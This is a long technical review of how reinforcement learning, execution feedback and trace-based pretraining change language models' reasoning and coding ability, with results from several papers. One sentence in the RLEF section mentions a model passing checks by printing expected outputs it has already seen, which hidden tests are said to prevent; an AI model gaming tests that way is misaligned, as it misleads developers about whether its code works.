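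If each step succeeds independently with probability $p$, a chain of $M$ steps succeeds with probability $p^M$. A model that gets each step right 30% of the time completes a five-step chain in 0.24% of attempts. Raising the step rate to 70% brings this to 17%. The experiment's results roughly followed this rule, with correlations of 0.69 to 0.96 between the product of the step success rates and success on whole chains. Of the problems that the starting models failed in all 128 attempts, 22.6% had a success rate of at least 12.5% after training, and the average rate among that 22.6% was about 60%.

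Wang and colleagues call this a new capability, but 128 failures show only that the success rate was probably below about 2.3%. If the rate were 0.24%, a thousand attempts would have about a 91% chance of including a correct chain, and a researcher who ran that many would say the ability was already there. Whether the capability counts as new therefore depends on how many attempts the test allows. The experiment does show that the improvement can't have come from making rare correct chains more common, because RL never rewarded a correct chain.

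Some of the improvement may not reflect better reasoning. The average reward started near zero and then rose sharply, which could partly be because the models were getting used to an unfamiliar notation or answer format. Most of the starting models had also already learned to follow instructions. RL made the Llama and Gemma models noticeably worse at some single operations that they had previously done well, while the Qwen models mostly avoided this.

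### Problems that no attempt solves

Cai and colleagues wanted to train on problems that a model almost never solves. GRPO needs groups that contain both successes and failures. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, a group of $G$ independent attempts contains both with probability

$$1-(1-p)^G-p^G$$

For groups of eight, this is about 99% when $p$ is 0.5 but only 8% when $p$ is 0.01. Ordinary RL therefore spends most of its effort on problems of middling difficulty. To reach the harder ones, Cai and colleagues ran three rounds of a curriculum, each with three steps:

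1. They made up to 256 attempts at each training problem and sorted the problems by how many attempts the first success took.
2. They fine-tuned the model on 20 to 43 worked solutions, which a teacher model wrote for problems that the model solved rarely or not at all.
3. They ran GRPO on a range of problems that included hard ones but still had enough successes to learn from.

Across five starting models and three mathematics tests, the curriculum raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The number of test problems that the models failed in all 256 attempts fell from 538 to 350, counting each model separately. Of the original 538, 226 became solvable and 312 remained unsolved, so the other 38 of the 350 must be problems that the models had solved before. Some changes in both directions would happen by chance, since a problem with a 0.3% success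 rate has only a 54% chance of being solved within 256 attempts. But chance should produce about as many losses as gains, so it can't explain 226 gains against 38 losses.

The teacher's solutions give the model outside information. Cai and colleagues compare the starting model, ordinary RLVR and the full curriculum, but not a model trained on the teacher's solutions without RL, so we can't tell how much the RL contributed. The curriculum also wasn't always better than ordinary RLVR, which reached a higher pass@256 on two of the three tests for Qwen3-8B.

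The starting scores are also surprisingly low. Qwen3-8B solved 20.3% of the MATH500 problems in one attempt, whereas Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, measured 76.0% for the base version of that model. This large a difference suggests that something in the test settings, such as the length limit or the answer format, lowered the scores. Part of the curriculum's gain could then come from learning to finish an answer in the expected form. Some results also differ between Cai and colleagues' tables. The curriculum-trained Qwen2.5-7B's pass@1 on MATH500 is 63.9% in one table and 46.1% in another.

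### Borrowing tokens from the RL model

The experiments described so far compare whole models. Zhang and colleagues at Meituan and two universities instead looked for the individual choices that make an RL-trained model better. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on mathematics problems, after removing duplicates of the 2022 and 2023 AIME problems from the training data. They then tested it on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. RL raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%.

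The base model and the RL model then wrote a single answer together. At each position, if both models gave the highest probability to the same token, the base model sampled the next token as usual. If their top tokens differed, the RL model's top token went into the answer, and both models continued from there. The RL model supplied about 4% of the tokens, and this mixed decoder reached a pass@1 of 18.4%, which recovers 90.5% of the gain from RL.

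The RL model begins its answers with "Alright, I have this problem", and every answer from the mixed decoder also began with "Alright", so the researchers tested the effect of that first word alone.

| Method | pass@1 (%) | Share of RL gain recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0 | 0 |
| Base model, opening with "Alright" | 13.2 | 35 |
| Same opening, base model's top token at disagreements | 14.7 | 51 |
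| Mixed decoder, RL model's top token at disagreements | 18.4 | 91 |
| RL model | 19.3 | 100 |

The opening probably directs the base model towards a more careful style of solution it learned in pretraining. But the 35% figure is uncertain. Extending the opening to "Alright, I" brought pass@1 to only 11.6%, and the base model's score varied between about 8.2% and 10.3% in repeated runs.

At the later tokens where the models disagree, using the base model's top token makes the text less random, but this recovered much less of the gain than using the RL model's token. So RL had changed which token ranked highest at these positions, and the new choice was better on average. A reward for correct answers provides information about which branch of a fork leads to a correct answer, which Apple's self-distillation had no way to learn.

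A small share of tokens can change most of an answer, because everything that follows depends on them. The base model's answers averaged about 3,200 tokens without the borrowed tokens and about 6,200 with them, close to the RL model's average of about 6,500. The 4% figure therefore doesn't measure how much RL changed the reasoning.

Zhang and colleagues examined the borrowed tokens in 38 correct answers to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. About three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording, and only 2.6% were openings or words that signal a pause or a second look, such as "Wait". Inserting these words by rule made the base model worse. The RL model uses "Wait" almost six times per answer, but forcing it before certain section headings cut the base model's pass@1 from 10.0% to 4.5%, so the benefit depends on using the word at the right moment.

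Written reasoning doesn't always contribute to a higher score. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 40 kinds of puzzle. They cut its reasoning short at different points and measured how much this changed the probability of its final answer. On 19 of the 40 tasks, the reasoning mattered less after RL than before. On tasks where the reasoning had little effect and was too vague for another model to follow, training the model to answer directly improved accuracy about as much as RL with written reasoning did. On these tasks, RL had apparently taught the model to reach the answer without the written steps.

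### Power sampling

If RL only sharpened the base model's distribution, power sampling, which sharpens whole answers without training, should be able to replace it. The version that Karan and Du proposed in *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) aims to draw answers with probability proportional to

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^\alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is greater than 1. With $\alpha=4$, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. To approximate this, the sampler drafts an answer, repeatedly rewrites parts of it, and tends to keep the rewrites that make the whole answer more probable under the base model. Karan and Du reported results close to GRPO's on MATH-500.

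Zhang and colleagues found smaller gains when they used the same settings. On MATH-500, power sampling raised the 4-billion-parameter model's pass@1 from 71.1% to 73.5%, compared with 84.4% for RL. Across three base models, it recovered between 18% and 27% of the gain from RL. With eight attempts at each of the 500 problems, the 4-billion-parameter model solved 400 using power sampling and 408 using ordinary sampling.

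Power sampling did not consistently improve scores on the harder AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. It raised the smaller model's score on the 2025 set from 9.6% to 13.8%, but always choosing the most likely token gave 13.3% with far less computation. An 8-billion-parameter model did worse with power sampling than with ordinary sampling on both sets.

The test limited answers to 8,192 tokens, which may have hurt power sampling. The share of AIME answers that never reached a final result rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and more of them ended in repetition. A longer limit or a sampler designed for long answers might improve the results. But like any form of sharpening, power sampling depends on the most probable answers being right, and they are often wrong for a model that solves only 10% of the problems in one attempt.

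### Keeping the base model's variety

Zhang and colleagues also measured what happens with many attempts at the 120 AIME problems.

| pass@k (%) | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 64 attempts | 128 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3 | 31.0 | 43.3 | 52.5 | 61.6 |
| RL model | 19.8 | 39.4 | 51.9 | 57.1 | 61.4 |
| Mixed decoder | 19.0 | 41.7 | 54.7 | 61.0 | 67.5 |

The base model catches up with the RL model at 256 attempts, much as Yue and colleagues found, although here it does not clearly pull ahead. The mixed decoder scores higher than both. It leads the RL model by 6.1 points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 11.0) and the base model by 5.9 points (−0.3 to 10.7), though the lead over the base model could be due to chance. An 8-billion-parameter model gave a similar result, with 68.3% for the base model, 66.8% for the RL model and 72.5% for the mixed decoder.

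Combining the models within an answer apparently keeps useful variety that the RL model has lost. Among 16 answers to the same problem, the base model produced 15.6 different openings on average, the mixed decoder 9.7 and the RL model 3.2. Using both models doesn't by itself explain the mixed decoder's result. Zhang and colleagues also tried choosing one model for each whole answer, picking the RL model 92% of the time. This matched the mixed decoder's pass@1 but reached only 61.5% at 256 attempts.

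The mixed decoder runs two models at every step, so equal numbers of attempts don't take equal computing time. It also needs a finished RL model, and the researchers treat it as a way to study RL rather than a practical method. Still, the result weakens one reading of the crossing curves, because RL can improve a model's choices and reduce their variety at the same time, and counting the problems the RL model solves on its own doesn't separate the two effects.

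### Selection, composition and new ability

The claim that RL works by selection has the strongest support. An outcome reward can only act on answers the model produces, and base models often match their RL-trained versions given enough attempts. The parity task shows the same process under controlled conditions. The claim that the base model sets a fixed upper limit on what RL can achieve has much weaker support. It relies on small open models, fairly short runs and a cut-off at some number of attempts. The choice of cut-off matters because a model gives almost every possible answer a probability above zero.

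For self-improvement, it matters more whether RL makes new problems solvable often enough to learn from. Wang and colleagues' example suggests how it could. With a 30% success rate on each step, only about 2% of groups of eight attempts at a five-step problem contain at least one correct chain. With a 70% success rate, about 77% do. RL on single steps could therefore make five-step problems usable for training, and progress on those might do the same for longer ones. Selecting correct attempts in each round would then add up to new abilities over several rounds.

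Wang and colleagues trained only on single operations, so they didn't take that next step. The models could also practise every step in their chains separately, with a correct answer for each. Real programming problems are rarely divided this way, and some need an idea that none of the easier problems contain. The loss of variety also hinders improvement over repeated rounds, because a solution that becomes rarer in one round is harder to select in the next.

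It is still an open question whether RL can give a model new ability on problems that the base model almost never solves. The curriculum experiment is the most direct attempt to show this, and more problems did become solvable, but each round used solutions from a teacher. The best available model has no stronger teacher. If all its attempts fail, a pass-or-fail reward gives no information about what to change. In programming, however, even a failed attempt usually provides some information, either an error message or a wrong output.

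## Learning from error messages as well as pass or fail

Suppose a model has to write a function that returns the average of a list of numbers, or 0 if the list is empty. It writes this:

```python
def average(xs):
    return sum(xs) / len(xs)
```

Suppose a model writes a function that works on ordinary lists but crashes on an empty one. Python prints `ZeroDivisionError: division by zero` and the line number, and the test program adds the input, `[]`. A programmer who read the full message would fix the function in seconds. A pass-or-fail reward reduces the message to a zero, which carries at most one bit of information per attempt.

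Developers can show error messages to the model and let it revise the program, or use them to work out which tokens in the failed program to change through training.

### Self-repair by prompting

Self-repair worked poorly when researchers first tested it carefully. Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, gave models the error messages from their failed programs and asked them to explain each failure and write a corrected version. They didn't train the models. Every repair uses up an attempt, so they compared repair with sampling the same number of independent programs.

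On 300 problems from APPS, GPT-4's pass rate with ten initial programs and one repair each was 1.05 times its rate with twenty independent programs. With two initial programs and ten repairs each, the ratio was 0.97. Repair mostly didn't help weaker models on these problems.

GPT-4 often misunderstood why its programs had failed. Researchers judged 32 of its 80 explanations clearly inaccurate, compared with 7 of 80 written by human programmers. For 40 of the failed programs, replacing GPT-4's explanations with human ones raised the share of successful repairs from 33.3% to 52.6%. The failures therefore contained useful information that GPT-4 was missing.

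### Reinforcement learning on revisions

Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RLEF*, trained models to use this information. RLEF stands for reinforcement learning from execution feedback, and each training episode at Meta was a short conversation:

1. The model reads a competitive programming problem and writes a Python program.
2. A computer runs the program on the problem's public tests, of which there is often only one.
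3. If a test fails, the model sees the input with the expected and actual outputs, an error trace, or a notice that the program ran out of time or memory. It then writes a new program, with its earlier attempts still in view.
4. When a program passes the public tests, or after the third program, the computer runs the last one on hidden tests.

The reward is +1 if the last program passes every test and −1 if it fails any. Each response without valid code lowers the reward by 0.2, and a further penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. The hidden tests prevent the model from passing with a program that just prints expected outputs it has already seen.

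The model reads the error messages as text, but they don't affect the reward. Training gives every token in a response the same weight.

Gehring and colleagues took Llama models that could already follow instructions, trained them on about 12,700 problems from the CodeContests collection, and tested them on 165 others. In the last column of the table, a model can write a hundred programs for each problem. The researchers submit ten of them and count the problem as solved if any of the ten is correct.

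| Model | Up to 3 programs (%) | 10 chosen from 100 programs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.0 8B | 3.2 → 12.1 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.5 → 16.0 | 24.8 → 28.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 27.5 → 40.1 | 50.3 → 54.5 |

(The paper's text gives 38.0% instead of 40.1% in two places.) With at most three programs, the 70-billion-parameter model did better than AlphaCodium, a system of hand-designed prompts for GPT-4, which solved 29% with a hundred programs. But RL raised the 70-billion-parameter model's score by 12.6 points with three programs and by only 4.2 with a hundred. Gehring and colleagues suspect that RL made the model's programs less varied, the same effect that let base models catch up with RL-trained ones over many attempts.

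### What the content of the messages adds

The next table compares three independent programs with up to three programs in one conversation.

| Model | Independent programs (%) | Revision with feedback (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, before RL | 11.8 | 10.5 |
| 8B, after RL | 9.7 | 16.0 |
| 70B, before RL | 26.2 | 27.4 |
| 70B, after RL | 30.3 | 40.1 |

Before RL, feedback barely helped the models, much as Olausson and colleagues had found. The models often returned the same program unchanged, even when given the error. After RL, revision beat independent sampling by 6.3 points for the smaller model and 9.8 for the larger one. The smaller model's entire gain came from revising, because it became worse at writing independent programs.

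In one conversation, different error messages led the trained 70-billion-parameter model to make different repairs. The problem gives two numbers, $l$ and $r$, and asks for the largest remainder possible when dividing one whole number in that range by another that is no larger. The model's first program printed 13 where the answer was 12. Its second tried every possible divisor, which was correct but too slow for numbers up to a billion. After the timeout message, the model found a formula for the best divisor and passed all the tests.

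Revision could also help without the details in the messages, since a failure alone is reason to try something else. To test this, the researchers replaced the true messages with ones from a faulty solution to an unrelated problem. The conversation still ended when a program passed the real public tests, so the model still received correct pass-or-fail feedback, but with the wrong error details.

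With unrelated messages, the trained models repaired far fewer programs. Pass@1 fell, and the drop grew as the researchers allowed more revisions. Pass@10 fell only slightly, which suggests that varied guesses across ten conversations can make up for much of the missing information. The control may overstate the value of true messages, because a misleading message could be worse than no message.

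Training comparisons support the same conclusion. When Gehring and colleagues trained the 70-billion-parameter model on single programs with a pass-or-fail reward, it solved 32.9% of the problems once they let it revise, compared with 40.1% after training on conversations. The smaller model solved 10.9% and 16.0%, respectively. In another run, the smaller model always wrote three programs during training and received no test results between them. It also reached 10.9%, barely above its starting score. That run removed both the error messages and the public pass-or-fail result, so it doesn't show the effect of removing the messages alone.

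The team also tried filtered self-training, collecting 313,639 successful conversations from the 70-billion-parameter model and fine-tuning both models to predict the final, correct programs. Their test scores fell slightly, from 27.5% to 27.2% and from 10.5% to 10.0%. Next-token training on checked output clearly failed here where RL succeeded, probably because the original model rarely used the error messages well, so its successful conversations included few good examples of repair. RL kept drawing new conversations as the model improved, and it also made failed revisions less likely. However, the team compared one round of filtering with 8,000 RL updates, so repeated filtering might have done better.

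Training on whole conversations takes more compute as they grow longer. Jiang, Lupu and Bachrach (2025) instead trained models on one revision at a time in *Bootstrapping Task Spaces for Self-Improvement*. Their method, ExIt, stores attempts from earlier in training and starts new revisions from those where results varied most. In mathematics, a model trained this way kept correcting its answers over 16 revisions, although its training examples had averaged fewer than two.

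ExIt also improved the programs that a 7-billion-parameter model wrote for machine learning competitions, where the model received error traces. After 16 revisions on three unseen tasks, the model scored 58.6% with ExIt and 48.0% with ordinary GRPO. But revising added 8.4 points with ExIt and 9.1 with GRPO, so ExIt's advantage came from better first attempts rather than better use of the error traces.

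### A training signal for every token

In RLEF, an error message affects training only through the programs that the model writes after reading it. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduces self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), which uses the message to assess the failed program itself. Unlike Apple's simple self-distillation, SDPO depends on feedback.

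The same model has two roles. As the student, it reads the problem $x$ and writes a program $y$. A computer runs the program and returns feedback $f$. As the teacher, the model reads both $x$ and $f$, then goes through the student's program and computes the probability of every possible next token at each position. It doesn't write a new program. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's by reducing the loss

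$$L(\theta)=\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\Big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\Big\|\,\mathrm{stopgrad}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,f,y_{<t})\big)\Big)$$

Here $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$ measures how far the student's distribution $p$ is from the teacher's distribution $q$. The stopgrad operator keeps the teacher fixed during the update, so the student moves towards the teacher and not the reverse. If the feedback is empty, the two distributions are identical and the gradient is zero, as it was for unfiltered samples.

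In the `average` example, suppose the model has written the first line and is about to begin the second. The probabilities might look like this:

| Next token | Student | Teacher, after reading the error | Log of teacher ÷ student |
|---|---|---|---|
| `return` | 0.90 | 0.30 | −1.10 |
| `if` | 0.05 | 0.60 | +2.48 |
| All others | 0.05 | 0.10 | +0.69 |

The last column is each token's weight in the policy gradient. Training makes `return` less likely and `if` more likely, which moves the student towards checking for an empty list. The teacher and student agree on the first line, `def average(xs):`, so its weights are close to zero.

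GRPO gets much less information. It learns nothing from a group in which every attempt crashes on the empty list. If one attempt begins with the right check and passes, its positive weight cancels the failures' negative weights on the first line, which all the attempts share. After that line, GRPO lowers the probability of every token in the failed programs, including the correct formula `sum(xs) / len(xs)`.

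SDPO's target is a distribution over next tokens, much as in pretraining. If the student and teacher were swapped in the KL term, the loss would have the same gradient as ordinary next-token training on tokens drawn from the teacher. Hübotter and colleagues used a symmetric divergence and a slowly changing teacher because both made training more stable. The new information comes from running the program, and the model's existing knowledge turns it into preferences about tokens.

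This makes the signal detailed, but it can be wrong. If the model attributes the error to the wrong line, SDPO trains the student to make the wrong correction, because the loss doesn't depend on whether the teacher's preferred program would pass. GRPO's signal is less detailed, but it comes directly from the test results.

### Results on new problems

Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO on LiveCodeBench v6. Qwen3-8B started at 27.9% and reached 48.8% with SDPO, compared with 41.2% with GRPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final score after generating a quarter as many programs.

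Besides the error message, the teacher could often see a correct program from another attempt at the same problem. In shorter runs, error messages alone brought the model to 39.9%, correct programs alone to 42.6%, and both together to 48.3%. Adding error messages to the correct programs thus raised the score by 5.7 points.

These figures don't show how well the model solves new problems, because the team trained and tested it on the same ones, hiding only half of each problem's tests during training. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, split the problems themselves into training and test halves. They trained three models for 200 steps, with four runs of each method, and measured the change on the unseen half.

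| Model | GRPO (points) | SDPO (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +3.7 | −2.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | +4.9 | −0.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +2.6 | −9.9 |

SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's score on the training problems by 18.4 points, even when solutions were checked with hidden tests. It was ahead of GRPO at 80 steps, about where the original comparison ended, but GRPO overtook it on both Qwen models after about 160 steps. SDPO had quickly taught the models to solve particular problems without making them better at programming in general. Models trained with SDPO also produced fewer distinct solutions to each problem than those trained with GRPO.

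The training set was half of LiveCodeBench v6, only about 65 problems, and a larger one might reduce this overfitting. But a model trained with GRPO on the same problems still improved on new ones.

Error messages may also add little when the reward is already detailed. In *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026), a 120-billion-parameter model wrote code for graphics processors and could receive a graded reward for the code's speed. SDPO scored 26.3% when the teacher saw execution feedback and 30.4% when it didn't. The gap is uncertain because the result with feedback varied by 8.6 points between problem sets or runs, but SDPO scored higher without feedback on all three random seeds.

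RLEF therefore gives better evidence that the content of error messages can help with new problems. In RLEF, the model uses the message when writing its next program, and hidden tests check whether the revised program works.

### When every attempt fails

SDPO's main advantage over pass-or-fail training is that the model can start learning before its first success. Hübotter and colleagues tested this on nine LiveCodeBench problems for which Qwen3-8B had less than a 3% chance of writing at least one correct program in 64 attempts. They trained the model separately on each problem, using feedback from its failures.

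Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a correct program in 53.2% of cases, compared with 41.5% for independent sampling and 35.6% for keeping the error messages in the prompt without training. SDPO was also the only method to solve one of the problems, which it did after 321 attempts. On most of the hard problems, the teacher couldn't write a correct program after reading a single message, so the successes came from many partial corrections.

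Overfitting matters less here because the aim is to solve one problem. A program that passes the tests could then become training data for the model's next version, which would help with the coverage problem. But the evidence is thin. The nine problems include only those that at least one method eventually solved, and SDPO still failed in almost half the cases.

Several later methods use the teacher mainly for failures. *I-SDPO* (2026) uses it while every attempt in a group fails, then switches to the reward once one succeeds. Qwen3-8B trained this way averaged 70.3% on science questions, 4.6 points above SDPO and 13.6 above GRPO. *OPRD* (2026) similarly trains coding agents to imitate their successful runs and uses a teacher with an added reminder to correct the failed ones. Teacher feedback on failures could be especially useful for agents because, as *SWE-Ladder* (2026) points out, RL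 for software agents still mostly scores whole runs and gives little guidance on individual steps.

All these methods require a model that can already make some use of feedback. SDPO's advantage over GRPO shrank with smaller Qwen3 models, and on Qwen2.5-1.5B it did worse than GRPO. The models in RLEF and in Hübotter and colleagues' main experiments had already been post-trained. In a mathematics experiment in *Rebellious Student* (2026), SDPO reduced Qwen3-8B-Base's score to zero within 20 steps. The paper attributes such failures to the loss of words like "wait" that accompany careful reasoning, so the result doesn't show that base models can't understand error messages. Pretraining might better prepare base models to use feedback if it included records of what programs do as they run.

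## Feedback inside pretraining: execution traces and rewarded predictions

After pretraining, RLEF and SDPO teach a model to use the results of running programs. Developers can also introduce feedback during pretraining. They can keep the next-token loss but train on text that records what programs do when they run, or they can keep ordinary text and reward the model for thinking that helps it predict that text.

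Meta's Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model released in September 2025, is the main example of changing the training text. Meta pretrained it on 8 trillion tokens of ordinary text and code, then trained it on another 5 trillion in a stage called mid-training, which used the same next-token loss on a different mixture of data. About 30% of that mixture was specialised data, chiefly traces of running Python programs and records of agents working on real software.

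### Predicting a program line by line

A trace lists the values of a program's local variables before each line runs. This function is meant to return the last item of a list:

```python
def last(xs):
    n = len(xs)
    return xs[n]
```

Python numbers items from 0, so the last item of a two-item list is `xs[1]`, and the function fails. In simplified form, the trace of `last([5, 7])` is:

```
xs = [5, 7]       next line: n = len(xs)
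xs = .., n = 2    next line: return xs[n]
IndexError: list index out of range
```

The two dots mark a value that hasn't changed. During training, the model reads the function and its input and predicts the trace token by token. To predict the third line, it has to work out that the list has no item at index 2. A model that sees only the source file can learn that `return xs[n]` is a plausible line, but the file doesn't show that the line fails on this input.

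Python determines the values in the trace, so the zero result for a model's own samples doesn't apply.

According to *CWM*, the team collected Python functions from online sources, generated inputs for them automatically, and traced more than 120 million functions. It also traced solutions to programming contests and the tests of over 21,000 software project environments. The team then used a Qwen model to rewrite many of the traces in plain English, and discarded any version that ended with the wrong output.

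The other new data came from 3 million agent sessions, in which larger Llama and Qwen models worked on copies of real projects. In 55% of the sessions, the agent tried to fix an issue users had reported. In the rest, it tried to fix a bug planted by a program, for example by swapping two variables or deleting a return statement. In later self-play built on the Code World Model, the agent plants the bugs itself. The team kept the failed sessions because it wanted the model to learn how a computer responds to commands, including bad ones. The model learned to predict both the agent's commands and the computer's responses, but the team left half of the responses out of the loss because they were too alike.

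### What the traces and sessions added

To measure the effect of each kind of data, the team trained 8-billion-parameter models on the same 6 trillion tokens, then on different mixtures of 1 trillion tokens. It then fine-tuned each model without an RL stage. CruxEval-O tests whether a model can predict the output of a short Python function. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 issues from real software projects, and a solution counts only if it passes hidden tests.

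| Special data in mid-training | CruxEval-O (%) | Next-token loss on agent sessions | SWE-bench Verified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4 | 0.39 | 14.6 |
| Code changes from GitHub | 44.6 | 0.37 | 18.6 |
| Code changes and traces | 73.9 | 0.38 | 18.4 |
| Code changes, traces and agent sessions | 74.5 | 0.29 | 22.1 |

Training on execution traces raised output prediction scores by 29 points but had no visible effect on fixing real issues. Training on agent sessions added 3.7 points on SWE-bench Verified, which is 18 or 19 issues, so some of the gain could be noise. It's also unclear which part of the sessions helped. Models with 70 and 235 billion parameters wrote the commands, so an 8-billion-parameter model could have improved by imitating a better agent. Training one model only on the commands and another only on the computer's responses would separate the effect of imitation from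 the effect of learning what the commands do.

Compared with Qwen3-32B, the full-size model is also better at predicting what programs do than at writing them. Without written reasoning, it scored 11 points higher on CruxEval-O, which tests output prediction. It scored 3 points higher on one set of programming exercises and 5 points lower on another. When both models could reason first, each scored about 94% at judging whether a program would ever stop.

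Traces could still help indirectly by giving RL a better starting point. The team expected this because a model that can foresee the effect of a change should waste fewer attempts. The comparison of 8-billion-parameter models stops before RL, so it can't test that expectation.

### Separating mid-training from reinforcement learning

The finished Code World Model fixed 53.9% of SWE-bench Verified issues in one attempt, but very little of that ability was usable straight after mid-training. The model was meant to reason between commands, a format new to it, and when it was fine-tuned without examples of that format, it fixed hardly any issues.

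The team produced the examples by training the model with RL on software issues and keeping the best successful sessions. It then fine-tuned the original mid-trained model on them. Over three rounds, the fine-tuned model's score rose from 30% to 37% and then 43%. A final stage of RL on software, contest programming and mathematics added about 11 points, bringing the score to 53.9%. The earlier 43% also depended on RL, because RL-trained models had generated the sessions. The 8-billion-parameter models probably benefited from such sessions too, since the team fine-tuned them on similar data.

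RL also had no successes to learn from on 5,700 of the 12,600 training issues, because the model failed all of its attempts at them, at least 32 per issue. For those issues, the team added the hidden test to the prompt, which raised the success rate to about 30%, and removed the test later in training.

The effect of RL is clearer in output prediction. Before RL, the model scored 87.3% on CruxEval-O by writing out a full trace and 83.3% by reasoning in ordinary language. After RL, it scored 87.7% with traces and 94.3% with ordinary-language reasoning. The model had practised reasoning during RL but not writing traces, and it ended up predicting outputs more accurately in ordinary language than in the trace format it had learned from 120 million functions. The ordinary-language reasoning was longer, though, averaging 1,164 tokens against 497 for the traces.

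### Where simulated execution breaks down

Rahmani (2026), in *Debugging Code World Models*, examined the errors that remain. When the model traced programs from HumanEval, almost half of its failures came from traces that exceeded the 8,000-token limit. A short loop can run thousands of times, and the model has to write out the variables on every pass.

Most of the other failures on CruxEval-O involved strings, which are pieces of text inside a program. Strings made up 46% of the correct outputs but 73% of the wrong predictions. Rahmani then tested chains of simple functions, each applied to the result of the one before. On numbers, lists and other non-text data, the model got all 70 chains of five functions right. On strings, its accuracy was 75% for chains of two and 25% for chains of five.

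Accuracy on those string functions averaged 95.3% when each was used alone. If errors were independent, five in a row would succeed about 79% of the time, so something about chaining makes each step harder. Rahmani attributes this to how the text is divided into tokens. The separator `-.` is a single token on its own, but inside `a-.-.b` the same characters fall into different tokens, so a model that has to split the text at each separator can't find the separator's token there. This explanation is plausible, but he didn't train a model with other tokens to confirm it.

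A separate test used programs that repeatedly reorder five variables. The model's accuracy collapsed beyond 64 steps, usually because the next line it wrote wasn't in the program. When Rahmani supplied the correct line at each step, the model still had the right values after 128 steps 90% of the time, so it could update the variables reliably but couldn't keep track of which line came next.

### Simulated test results in contest programming

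Even an imperfect simulation can help a model revise its own code. In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026) started with the pretrained version of the Code World Model and, during post-training, taught it to simulate programs. They fine-tuned it on about 80 million English descriptions of traces, then used RL to reward correct predictions of a program's output and correct solutions to contest problems.

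The trained model writes a program and predicts its output on the public tests, whose correct outputs the problem provides. It then submits the program or writes a new one, up to ten programs in total. The procedure follows RLEF, except that the model's predictions replace the real test results. The table compares this procedure with the same procedure using real results and with a model trained only to solve problems in one attempt.

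| Method | CodeContests pass@1 (%) | LiveCodeBench pass@1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One program | 60.8 | 61.0 |
| Up to ten programs, simulated results | 63.2 | 62.3 |
| Up to ten programs, real results | 65.3 | 63.8 |

Simulated results gave about half the gain of real ones. The gains are small, since one point is about three problems on either set, and revision uses more computation. The learned simulator also had a drawback. On CodeContests, the revising model's first programs were correct 57.8% of the time, 3 points below those of the model that only solves problems. Revision more than made up for this, fixing 10.4% of all attempts and breaking 5.0%.

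The official Code World Model had also trained on traces, but the same procedure lowered its CodeContests score by 4.8 points. It often predicted the outputs wrongly and failed to use the feedback. Training on traces was evidently not enough, and the model also needed training to revise programs using its predictions. During that second kind of training, Maimon and colleagues gave it real test results, and they used simulated ones only for the final evaluation.

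Running a contest program is quicker than simulating it. Simulation would be more valuable for programs that take hours, such as those that train other models. But these experiments cover only single-file contest programs, and a program that runs for hours performs far more steps than a model can write out. The simulator also learned about programs only from real runs and existing text. A model trained on its own simulated results, without further real runs, would be like Yi and colleagues' learner with a biased verifier and would drift towards the simulator's mistakes.

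### Rewarding a thought for the text it predicts

Traces exist only for programs. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, proposed a reward that works on any text. RLP stands for reinforcement learning pre-training. The model reads the start of a document, writes a thought, and then predicts the next token. The reward measures how much the thought helped:

$$r(c)=\log\frac{p(x\mid h,c)}{q(x\mid h)}$$

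Here $x$ is the real next token, $h$ is the text before it, $c$ is the thought, and $p$ is the probability the model gives the token after writing the thought. The baseline $q$ is the probability that a slowly changing average of the model's recent versions gives the token without a thought. Using this average makes it harder for the model to raise its reward without predicting better.

Suppose a document contains "17 times 23 is" and the next token is "391", to which the baseline gives a probability of 0.02. The model writes four thoughts:

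| Thought | Probability of "391" | Reward | Weight in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 340 and 51 correctly | 0.80 | +3.69 | +3.61 |
| Estimates a little under 400 | 0.10 | +1.61 | +0.84 |
| Repeats the question | 0.02 | 0.00 | −1.30 |
| Adds wrongly and gets 381 | 0.005 | −1.39 | −3.15 |

The first reward is $\log(0.80/0.02)=\log 40\approx3.69$. As in GRPO, each thought's weight depends on the group's rewards. The weight is the thought's reward minus the group's average of 0.98, multiplied by 4/3 to correct for including the thought's own reward in the average. Training makes the tokens of the first two thoughts more likely and those of the other two less likely. It doesn't apply the ordinary next-token loss to "391".

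Averaged over real text, the reward equals the amount by which thinking lowers the next-token loss, so the model is still learning to predict the next token. RL is needed because the document contains no thoughts to imitate, so training has to sample thoughts from the model and reinforce the ones that improve the prediction.

This could let a model learn from texts that ordinary training can't exploit. In the parity task, the model learned almost nothing from texts that gave only the answer. Without a thought, it gives the right product a probability of 0.5. A thought that correctly works out the running products would raise this to nearly 1, for a reward of about 0.69. However, RLP could reinforce such a thought only if the model sometimes wrote one.

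RLP needs no test suite or answer key, but it does need text from outside the model. Suppose the next token came from the baseline's own distribution instead of a real document. The expected reward for a thought would then be

$$\sum_x q(x\mid h)\log\frac{p(x\mid h,c)}{q(x\mid h)}=-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\cdot\mid h)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid h,c)\big)\le 0$$

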